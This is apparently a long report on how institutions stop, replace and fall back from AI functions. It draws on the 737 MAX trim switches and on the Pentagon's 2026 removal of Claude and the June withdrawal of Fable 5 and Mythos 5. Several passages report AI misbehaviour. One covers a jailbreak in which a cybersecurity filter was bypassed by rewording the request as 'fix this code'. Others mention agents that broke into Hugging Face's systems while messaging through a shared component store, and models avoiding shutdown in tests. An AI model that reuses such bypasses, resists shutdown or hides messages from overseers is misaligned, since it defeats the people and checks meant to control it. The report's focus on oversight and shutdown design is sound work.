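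Earlier 737s had two separate cut-out switches, according to the US aviation regulator's rule on the 737 MAX's return to service, FAA (2020). The one marked "auto" stopped all trim commands from the flight computers, and the one marked "main" stopped those from the pilots' thumb switches. On the MAX, either switch stopped both, so pilots could no longer turn off the automation and keep their electric trim.

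According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, the Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches after MCAS had activated twice. This stopped MCAS but left them only a hand-turned wheel for moving the tail. The cockpit recording described in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* suggests that both pilots strained to turn the wheel and found it wasn't working. The FAA attributes the heavy force needed to turn it to the aircraft's high speed and badly misplaced tail. The pilots then appear to have switched the electric power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

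Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, said the older switches would have saved the flight, because Boeing could have told pilots to use only the one for automation (Baker and Gates, 2019, *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*). Boeing replied that its procedure had always been for pilots to flip both switches, and that the new wiring matched it. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and pilot, thought the switches had to be as simple as possible, because someone pulling on the controls with 80 to 100 pounds of force is in no state to troubleshoot.

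Lemme's certainty is hard to justify, because nobody can know what the crew would have done with different switches and instructions. But Moss's point about simplicity doesn't require the switch to remove electric trim. The order of steps also mattered, because Boeing's checklist suggested pilots could use electric trim to relieve the forces before cutting the power.

A switch should turn off the faulty function but keep whatever its fallback needs running. If the switch for a hospital's sepsis-detection AI also cut off the blood-test results on the ward's screens, nurses would lose information they need to look for sepsis themselves. The hospital can give wards one plainly labelled switch for each function and leave finer controls, such as those for a single data feed, to its engineers.

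### Automatic cut-offs

The FAA declined requests for a switch that would turn off only MCAS, partly because the redesigned system turns itself off. It compares readings from two sensors, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS stops for the rest of the flight. A warning light comes on, the pilots can still use their thumb switches, and mechanics must repair the fault before the aircraft flies again.

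Many commenters on the rule wanted a third sensor, so that if one failed, the other two could outvote it and MCAS could keep running. The FAA judged this unnecessary because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS. Similarly, if a hospital can do without an AI function for a while, a disagreement between two independent checks is reason enough to stop it, even if nobody yet knows which check is wrong.

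Office software more often uses a *circuit breaker*, a program that counts a component's errors and stops sending it work when the count passes a threshold. After a pause, it lets a few test requests through and restores the connection if they succeed.

Choosing the threshold means balancing false alarms against missed faults. If 2% of an AI function's outputs normally fail a basic check and the breaker examines them in batches of 50, an average of one output per batch will fail.

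| Failures in a batch of 50 that trigger the cut-off | Chance of a needless stop, per batch | Needless stops at 1,000 outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.8% | About three every two days |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | About one every 16 days |

If the failure rate rises to 20%, the higher threshold still catches the fault in the first batch 98% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, errors often cluster, for example when one clinic sends badly formatted data, so needless stops would be more common.

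A breaker can count only errors that software can detect, such as a late reply or an empty field. Sardana (2026), in *Mission-Critical AI*, warns that many AI incidents come from silent changes in behaviour, in which the model keeps running but becomes "progressively wrong". A hospital can watch for indirect signs of this, such as doctors rewriting more of the scribe's drafts. With agents, danger may build up over several steps that look harmless. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened.

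Restarting a function automatically requires more caution than stopping it automatically. If the function affects patients, someone should find the cause of the stop before restoring it, as mechanics must with MCAS.

### A ladder of fallbacks

Sardana recommends that critical systems have several modes of operation: full automation in normal conditions, fixed rules when the model is uncertain, human supervision for sensitive decisions, and a controlled reduction of service when safety limits are exceeded. An institution can arrange its fallbacks in a similar order and move down the list only as far as it must.

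For the sepsis function, the first fallback is an earlier version of the model. Next come the fixed screening rules, then nurses who check each patient at set times. If there are too few nurses, the last fallback is to suspend part of the service, perhaps by sending new patients to another hospital. Software can also use a fallback for only some requests. For example, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with filters that passed requests touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

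The available fallbacks depend on why the function was stopped. If an update made the model worse, the earlier version will probably work. If the provider has withdrawn from the contract, both versions may be unavailable. If the laboratory is sending corrupted results, the old model and the fixed rules will produce errors too, so the hospital has to skip both and rely on nurses at the bedside.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

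Some of Amazon's engineers think having a fallback is often worse than having none. Jacob Gabrielson argues this in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. He wrote in a 2019 blog post that the article grew out of a 2006 internal paper called "Modes Considered Harmful".

Gabrielson's main example is an outage around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show a shipping speed for every product. The central database couldn't answer so many queries, so each web server ran a *cache*, a program that keeps copies of recent answers. As a fallback, the programmers had each server query the database directly if its cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses around the world stopped too because they used the same database.

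Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the shipping speeds. Testing one server would not have revealed the danger, because it appeared only when many servers failed together. Gabrielson argues that most fallbacks have similar weaknesses. They run so rarely that faults stay hidden for months or years, by which time the programmers have forgotten how the code works. They put sudden extra load on other systems. They are usually worse than the normal method, since otherwise the company would use them all the time. They also start when something else is already going wrong.

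Amazon prefers to make the main system more reliable or to send data out in advance. For example, its servers receive passwords that stay valid for many hours, so they can keep working if the system that issues the passwords fails. Where an alternative method is essential, Gabrielson recommends running it continuously alongside the normal one and regularly using its answers.

Engineers at DoorDash, an American delivery company, disagree and recommend adding fallbacks. They point out that when the connection to another program fails, repeating the request or trying another copy of that program won't help.

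Amazon's preferred remedy doesn't solve the problem of a partial shutdown, because even a reliable model can be withdrawn by its provider or banned by a court. An institution whose work can't stop needs a fallback, so the useful part of Gabrielson's argument is the advice to use the fallback regularly. An office with 1,000 cases a day could have staff handle 50 of them without AI, which would reveal an outdated form or a missing password within days.

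Regular use of the fallback has limits. A hospital shouldn't pick patients at random to receive a weaker sepsis check, but it can run the fixed rules on everyone in the background and compare their results with the model's. Only a full-scale drill can test whether staff who handle 50 cases a day could handle all 1,000, which is the kind of overload that brought Amazon down.

### Why a replacement model needs its own tests

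Replacing a withdrawn model with another may require changes to the surrounding software, because that software was fitted to the original model. Programmers worded the instructions, or *prompts*, by trying them on that model, and adapted its tools and the checks on its output to suit it. For example, a check might reject any doctor's note without the heading "Allergies". If the new model writes "Allergy history" instead, the software will reject good notes.

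Numerical scores cause a similar problem. Suppose a bank holds every payment with a fraud score above 80. The old model holds 1% of the bank's 100,000 daily payments, or 1,000, and the staff can review 1,200. A new model may rank payments just as well but give higher scores, so that 3% are above 80. The staff then receive 3,000 payments a day and fall behind by 1,800 each day. The bank can prevent this by running the new model on past payments and raising the threshold until it selects about 1%. It must still check which payments those are, because the new model may miss a type of fraud that the old one caught.

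Sardana recommends requiring approval steps before a new model goes into service and keeping numbered versions of the decision-making logic. Storing each model's prompts, thresholds and tests as one package also makes it safer to return to an earlier model, because reverting only the model would pair it with instructions written for its successor.

### The sequence of a clean stop

Suppose that at ten o'clock the hospital stops the function that prepares requests for insurers' approval. It has 40 requests in progress, and clerks are ready to take over. A clean stop has four steps:

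1. Refuse new work. The software sends every new request to the clerks.
2. Finish or save work in progress. The function gets ten minutes to complete 25 requests that are nearly done. The software saves ten longer drafts for the clerks. The other five have gone to insurers, who haven't confirmed receiving them.
3. Withdraw credentials. Technicians cancel the passwords and digital keys that let the function use other systems. They also cancel its scheduled tasks, such as a reminder due to go out the next day, and check that the old keys no longer work.
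4. Reconcile records. A clerk compares the function's log with the insurers' records and settles the five uncertain requests. If each request has a unique number and the insurers' software ignores repeats, the clerk can simply send them again.

Withdrawing credentials first would interrupt all 40 requests and leave far more to reconcile, but it is still the right choice if the function is doing harm. Perez notes that machinery standards make the same distinction between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. An institution should prepare both methods.

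### Six places to halt an agent

An agent's model and the program that carries out its decisions usually run on different companies' computers. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt such a system.

| Where | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still be carried out |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry or use another tool |
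| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls limit who can buy processors, not how they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and the loss of power may damage logs |

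Perez says the list is not exhaustive. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, so cutting that channel would have been another way to intervene.

A hospital typically controls the connections to tools, and sometimes the program's server, so its most dependable option is to cancel the agent's credentials, as long as it cancels all of them. For anything more, it needs the provider's or cloud company's telephone number and an agreement that they will act. Some models have avoided being stopped in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) finds the evidence too limited to support claims of catastrophic danger, but the tests are still a good reason to put the controls where the model can't reach them.

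Much of the necessary technology exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they run, and found that fifteen had a technical basis already in commercial use. They work only if the deployer cooperates, as a hospital stopping its own agent presumably would.

### When an agent has ordered half the supplies

Halting an agent in all six places would not recall a message, cancel an order or payment, or restore a changed record. Suppose a purchasing agent has to place 40 orders for a hospital's weekly supplies. It starts at six in the morning and places five an hour. At ten o'clock, after it has placed 20 orders, staff notice that it is ordering ten times the usual quantities and stop it. This prevents the other 20 orders but does not cancel those already placed.

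Staff now need *compensating transactions*, new actions that offset earlier ones they can't erase. They can cancel an order that hasn't left the warehouse. Goods already on a lorry have to be returned, perhaps for a fee. If a ward has opened a box, the hospital has to pay for it. Compensation therefore gets more expensive and less complete with time. Staff need their own working accounts with the suppliers, because they have just cancelled the agent's. They also need a record of the agent's orders, stored where the agent couldn't change or delete it.

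If the agent had been ordering the right quantities and the hospital had stopped it for another reason, such as a contract dispute, cancelling the 20 orders already placed would leave the wards short. A buyer should keep those orders and place the other 20 by hand, after checking for items that must be used together, such as syringes and needles.

The hospital could have limited the damage with *delayed finality*, a set interval between an instruction and its irreversible effect. If its purchasing system had held every order for two hours before releasing it, the ten orders placed since eight o'clock would still have been waiting at ten, and staff could have deleted them at no cost. They would have had to compensate only for the ten placed earlier. With a four-hour hold, they could have deleted all 20.

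Perez suggests similar delays for bank transfers, deleted files and outgoing messages, but only where the possible harm justifies the wait, and with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. For example, an urgent order for blood can't wait four hours. The hospital could instead let the agent prepare such orders and require a person to approve each one before the agent sends it, which takes minutes.

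## What happened when users had to give up a leading AI model in 2026?

Twice in 2026, the US government forced users to give up AI models from Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude. Early in the year, it told the Pentagon and other federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the military spent more than six months moving its classified work to other models. In June, it restricted exports of Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers worldwide within hours. Other models took over much of the work in both cases. The Pentagon had far more to rebuild because it had relied on Claude for over a year, while the public had had access to Fable 5 for only three days.

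### What the Pentagon had built on Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's security requirements for classified work. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. It summarized large amounts of unsorted information for analysts. A Reuters report in Air Force Times adds that staff used it to search large datasets, and that many wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

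Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like a free-roaming agent. It was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon, so removing it did not require cancelling weapon commands already under way. In this respect it was closer to a hospital's sepsis alert than to an agent that orders supplies. However, developers had used it to create agents that sifted large amounts of data, and they stood to lose those agents.

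The military's dependence was probably greatest in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps to select targets. Programmers had used Claude Code to build some of Maven's prompts and *workflows* (series of automated tasks). The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). A commander who lost part of Maven might therefore have had no older system to go back to.

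### The order to remove it

In contract talks, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed in February, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, the first time the government had applied that label to an American business. After a six-month phase-out, neither the military nor contractors doing work for it could use Claude for that work.

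The two designations were made under separate laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That ruling still stood in mid-November.

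Neither side claimed that Claude did its work badly, and many of the people who had to remove it thought it was the best model available. One contractor told Reuters that career IT staff hated the decision because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI.

### The slow part of replacing a model

A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple, and the magazine estimates that it takes minutes. The work on everything around the model takes longer.

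A replacement needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. If that had applied to every use of Claude, the military would have had neither Claude nor a certified replacement for 6 to 12 months after the six-month phase-out.

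In practice, most of the work moved much faster. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, calls the migration "fast-tracked". Saunders was giving one executive's estimate for a whole new system, and changing the model inside an approved system may take less time. The Pentagon could also speed up its own approvals, which a hospital waiting for an outside regulator can't do. If the Pentagon saved time by checking less, errors may appear later.

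Programmers also have to rebuild what they made for the old model. Palantir would have to replace Claude in Maven and rebuild parts of the software, one person familiar with the work told Reuters. As with any change of model, prompts and checks written for Claude might not work with its replacement.

Users also had to change their habits. Analysts who had worked with Claude for months knew roughly which of its answers to double-check. Suppose it often misread dates in scanned documents, so they learned to check them. The replacement may read dates well but confuse people with similar names. An analyst who keeps checking dates will waste time and miss the new errors. Kahn, who studies *automation bias* (people's tendency to trust machines too much), expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the change. The heaviest users had the most to relearn, because they had built the most elaborate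 workflows and knew Claude's faults best.

Until a replacement was ready, people did some of the work themselves. One official told Reuters that staff were using Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the data searches Claude had done. Excel needed no approval and everybody knew how to use it, but it was slow. A team that could search a dataset in minutes with Claude might need an afternoon with a spreadsheet, and would then have to choose which questions to leave unanswered.

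### Delay and exceptions

The Pentagon told its contractors, including major defence firms, to assess how much they relied on Anthropic's products and to start phasing them out. It was therefore still finding out where Claude was in use after deciding to remove it. With an up-to-date inventory, it could have estimated the work involved before setting the six-month limit.

The order met resistance inside the government. An official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but other people told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change. Some were still using Claude to create new workflows, which they would later have to replace. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly in the hope that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Another reason for delay was a preference for Claude. Some managers had to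 choose between committing fully to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

The military also kept using Anthropic's models for some of its most sensitive work. Reuters reported that Claude supported American operations during the conflict with Iran, and its sources said the military was still using the technology after the blacklisting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was using an early version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. One source said other parts of the department were using it too. At the same time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

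Such use is hard to reconcile with Claude being an urgent danger, but it is consistent with a phase-out. A grid operator cuts off ordinary districts before hospitals, and an institution withdrawing an AI function can reasonably leave the most critical work until last. But that work may also have the weakest fallback, and so may stay on the old model after the deadline.

### How far the Pentagon had got by September

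On 10 September, about a week after the six months ran out, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago".

Michael had led the department's negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in making the change look easy. Contractors who sell AI services had the opposite interest. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret. If it counts systems, a small office's chatbot may count as much as a platform that thousands of people use. A system can also be connected to a new model before staff have rebuilt every workflow or can work as fast as before.

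People who had used several models disagreed about which was best. According to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. One contractor had told Reuters in the spring that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models changed between the two accounts, so both could have been right when they were given.

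A US official told Vincent that work which took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official mainly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, which gave staff no way to build agents or use AI inside their email. Claude might have been little better than its rivals on the same platform, so the time difference doesn't reliably measure what the Pentagon lost by giving it up.

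Michael thought the department was wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. Having several approved models would remove the longest delay in a future withdrawal, but staff would still have to rebuild prompts and workflows unless they regularly ran the same work on more than one model.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go off on a Friday night

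Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, to find and repair flaws in important software.

That week, researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way around one of Fable 5's filters. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak on 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

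A person at Anthropic told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Herrera and Nolan also place the 90-minute deadline before the written order, but The Decoder, a technology news site, places it afterwards. The government wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Training and testing a new filter takes far longer than 90 minutes, so removal was the only practical option.

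The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models on.

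A provider can cut off some users and keep serving the rest only if it can tell them apart. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers the order covered, much as Ireland's health service shut down all its computers in 2021 because it could not tell which ones attackers had reached. A provider that had verified each business customer's country and staff could perhaps have kept some of them connected. Such checks would be expensive and intrusive, and few providers would have had a reason to make them before June 2026.

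Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, thought the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", but the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. A deployer therefore can't count on a legal dispute to delay a shutdown, because even a provider with a good case may stop the service before contesting the order.

### What users saw

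IsDown (2026), a service that tracks outages, recorded Anthropic's notice of the suspension at 8:50 p.m. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read the company's statement, found that Fable 5 was still working, and had a script send it a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and the next request failed at 9:59. Customers who saw the notice right away that Friday evening had a little over an hour's warning. Anthropic had about four and a half hours' warning from the written order and nine from the telephone call.

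The effect of losing Fable 5 depended on how customers reached it. People who opened a new chat got their usual default model or Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, according to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces. Programs that called Fable 5 by name got an error message recommending Opus 4.8 but weren't switched to it. Unless a program had a fallback, somebody had to change the model name by hand to get it working again. *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an article on the computer hardware site ServeTheHome, describes how a writer there had a software project stopped partway through.

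Automatically replacing the model keeps work moving, but users may not notice that a weaker model is now writing the answers. Returning an error makes the change obvious but stops the work. For a chatbot that drafts emails, automatic replacement is probably better. A bank that had tuned a fraud threshold to one model's scores would be safer with an error, provided that its own software then applied spending limits prepared in advance.

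Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products had to decide what to do on their customers' behalf. Notion, which makes note-taking and office software, removed Fable 5 from its personal assistant and moved customers' own agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, an older model. Pulsetic's *Notion Status* (2026) lists the incident as lasting from 13 June to 1 July, a little under 19 days, with a severity of "none". Notion's customers did not have to do anything, but an agent that could barely manage a task with Fable 5 might have failed at it with Opus 4.8.

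Opus 4.8 had an advantage as a fallback because Fable 5's filters had been sending it blocked requests since launch. Anthropic said at the time that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The connection between the two models was therefore in constant use, much as Amazon's engineers recommend for any fallback, but this traffic didn't test whether Opus 4.8 could also handle the other 95% of sessions. IsDown recorded raised error rates on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. A surge of users switching from Fable 5 could have caused the errors, but IsDown gives no cause, and Anthropic's models had similar errors on most days that month.

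### The people the order was not aimed at

The order restricted foreigners, but it also took a tool from American security staff. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5. The agency's *red teams*, which attack its own systems to find weaknesses, had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing and lost it too. One source said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older agreements. The NSA had itself been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

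About 100 security experts signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order took the best models away from people who defend computer networks, while attackers could use other tools. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who signed the letter and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the model the kinds of questions that defenders ask every day.

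Officials disagreed, and one told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos and that any model that did would have to go through the government first. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as an isolated problem and could have avoided the order by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can repeat the test on the publicly available models.

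If the result holds, it weakens the government's reason for the order. It also weakens part of the experts' complaint, because defenders could still get help with such routine flaws from another model during the suspension. The organisations with Mythos 5 had a stronger complaint. Anthropic says that model finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and nearly all human specialists, so an older model would not fully replace it.

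### A return in stages

Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June, two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to what it called "certain trusted partners". The first organisations to get it back were American. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

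The model came back first on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer and were promised access "as quickly as possible". A hospital or bank that buys AI through a cloud company may therefore lose access for longer than a person with a home subscription.

Fable 5 also returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to Opus 4.8, an older model. A software team that used Fable 5 to repair code could therefore get Opus 4.8's answers more often in July than in early June, under the same product name. An institution should test a restored AI function again before relying on it, even if the provider describes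 it as the same model.

The new filter switched off one behaviour and left the rest of the model running, whereas the order had removed two whole models. But the filter took more than two weeks of work by Anthropic, the government and others, while removing the models took an evening. An institution that wants to be able to switch off one behaviour at short notice has to build the means beforehand.

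The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. It was drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon's discovery would probably score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same things. Such a score could give AI providers and governments a trigger comparable to the grid frequency at which a power company must start cutting off customers. It would be much less precise, because people would have to judge each part of it.

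### How the two withdrawals compare

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | Over a year | Three days |
| Notice to users | Six months | About an hour |
| What stopped | All Anthropic models, for the military and its contractors' military work | Two models, for every customer |
| Fallback | Other companies' models once approved, with manual work in the meantime | An older Anthropic model, available at once |
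| Who bore the cost | Military staff, contractors such as Palantir, and Anthropic | Customers, companies with products built on the models, and Anthropic |
| How service resumed | With other companies' models | With the same models, in stages, after 14 to 19 days |

The scope of each order determined which fallbacks were left. An institution's easiest fallback is usually an earlier model from the same provider, because the prompts, contract and connections need the least change. The June order left Opus 4.8 in service, and most customers could go back to it with little or no change. The Pentagon's order covered everything Anthropic made, so each system needed another company's model. An institution should therefore plan separately for losing a model and for losing its supplier.

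Six months' notice helped the Pentagon by giving it time to approve replacements and move its systems one at a time. But it also gave staff time to hope for a settlement and to build new workflows on the model they were supposed to be leaving. Fable 5's users could not put off leaving. Fixed dates for moving particular systems, starting with the easy ones, would probably have made better use of the six months than a single deadline at the end.

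The Pentagon had to do most of the work of the stop it ordered, and could slow down where its own operations were at risk. In June, by contrast, the government gave the order, and Anthropic's customers had to deal with the consequences of a decision they had no part in. Apart from the NSA and other agencies with access, the government lost little by acting quickly. Someone who doesn't bear the consequences of a stop is likely to order it sooner and more broadly, which helps if the danger is real but causes needless disruption if it isn't.

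Hardly anyone could have reorganised a department around Fable 5 in three days, so its users still had the methods they had used the week before, which in many cases included Opus 4.8. Had customers relied on Fable 5 for two years, they might have dropped their older tools, hired fewer people or promised their own clients faster work. The June case therefore does not show that an institution can lose a leading model overnight without much trouble.

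The Pentagon's staff had made changes of this kind, but they had six months to undo them. Neither case combined long reliance with a sudden stop, the most dangerous combination for a hospital or a bank. That combination could easily have occurred. If the June order had covered all of Anthropic's models, organisations that had used Claude for years would have lost it at an hour's notice on a Friday night, and many would have turned to the same few competitors at once.

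### How much harm did the withdrawals do?

The evidence on harm comes mainly from what individuals told reporters. Pentagon staff described frustration, wasted effort and slower work, and Saunders described lost productivity, but Michael said the change had "been great". Vincent's report of Michael's remarks includes no figures for delayed operations or mistaken analyses. Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption in June, but did not say in its statements how many tasks failed.

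Military secrecy explains some of this. An analyst who missed something because a search took all afternoon might never find out, and the Pentagon probably wouldn't publish the case. In June, many customers may have lost only a few minutes. If a security team found a flaw two weeks late because it had no access to Mythos 5, the harm would depend on whether an attacker found the flaw first.

The Pentagon could still measure some of the effect, because its units changed models at different times. It could use the same subtraction that Neprash and colleagues applied to hospitals hit by ransomware. Suppose that analysts in one unit took 30 minutes over a standard search with Claude and 50 minutes after the change. In another unit, which still had Claude, the time rose from 30 to 35 minutes over the same months because everyone was busier. The estimated effect of losing Claude is then

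(50 − 30) − (35 − 30) = 15 minutes a search.

The Pentagon would also have to compare the quality of the results, because a faster model that missed more would look like an improvement if only speed were measured. The units that moved last may have had the hardest work, which would make the comparison less reliable.

Companies such as Notion could use their own records to check how many automated tasks failed on the night of 12 June when they lost Fable 5, how long it took to move each one to another model, and how often customers had to repeat or correct the work over the following weeks. Records from the first week of June would make a good baseline, because customers didn't have Fable 5 yet and were doing the same work with older models.

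## Can people still do the work once the AI is gone?

The last fallback for most AI functions is people, such as nurses who check patients for sepsis or the Pentagon staff who went back to searching data in Excel. This fallback can fail in four ways. Experienced staff may lose skills they no longer use, new staff may never learn them, and the institution may have cut the posts. Finally, staff who can still do the work by hand may refuse to, or put it off until the tool comes back.

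These losses add up. An office might have 40 people who can each handle ten cases a day without AI, just enough for the 400 urgent cases it gets daily. If it later cuts ten posts, the remaining 30 people can handle only 300. If they are also out of practice and manage eight each, the total falls to 240, and the backlog of urgent cases grows by 160 a day. Retraining can recover 60 of those, but the office would have to hire ten more people to handle the other 100.

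### Bainbridge's argument about automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which draws on industrial plants and some examples from aircraft, explains why people who supervise a machine get worse at doing its work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. But an operator who only watches gets no practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, but after years of watching may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced one does. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running.

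Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

Someone who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A nurse who has to start checking 30 patients for sepsis at ten o'clock may know the disease well but not know which patients have been getting worse since six.

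Watching the machine does not keep people ready to take over. Even highly motivated people can't pay proper attention to a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. They also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it decides faster and uses more information than they can.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time a failure leaves. An operator with several minutes can work out what is happening, but when there are only a few seconds, as in some reactor faults, only an automatic response will do. Aircraft failures often fall between the two. Pilots can't simply stop the aircraft, but they can gain time with manual responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. This takes frequent sessions in a realistic simulator. For plant operators, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Operators of the most reliable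 systems may need the most training, because they hardly ever have to step in.

Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and does not measure how fast any skill fades. That rate is also hard to work out from accidents, which can have other causes. For example, more practice might not have helped the Ethiopian Airlines pilots in 2019, because their trim wheel took so much force to turn.

### Do doctors get worse at finding growths?

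The closest measurements for AI come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using AI. Their 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared only the examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

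The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way, and it raises several objections to the Polish study. The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, compared two short periods, and included centres in only one country. The season or the mix of patients may also have changed between the periods. For instance, if doctors tended to use AI on the patients most likely to have growths, the examinations done without AI would have found fewer growths even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

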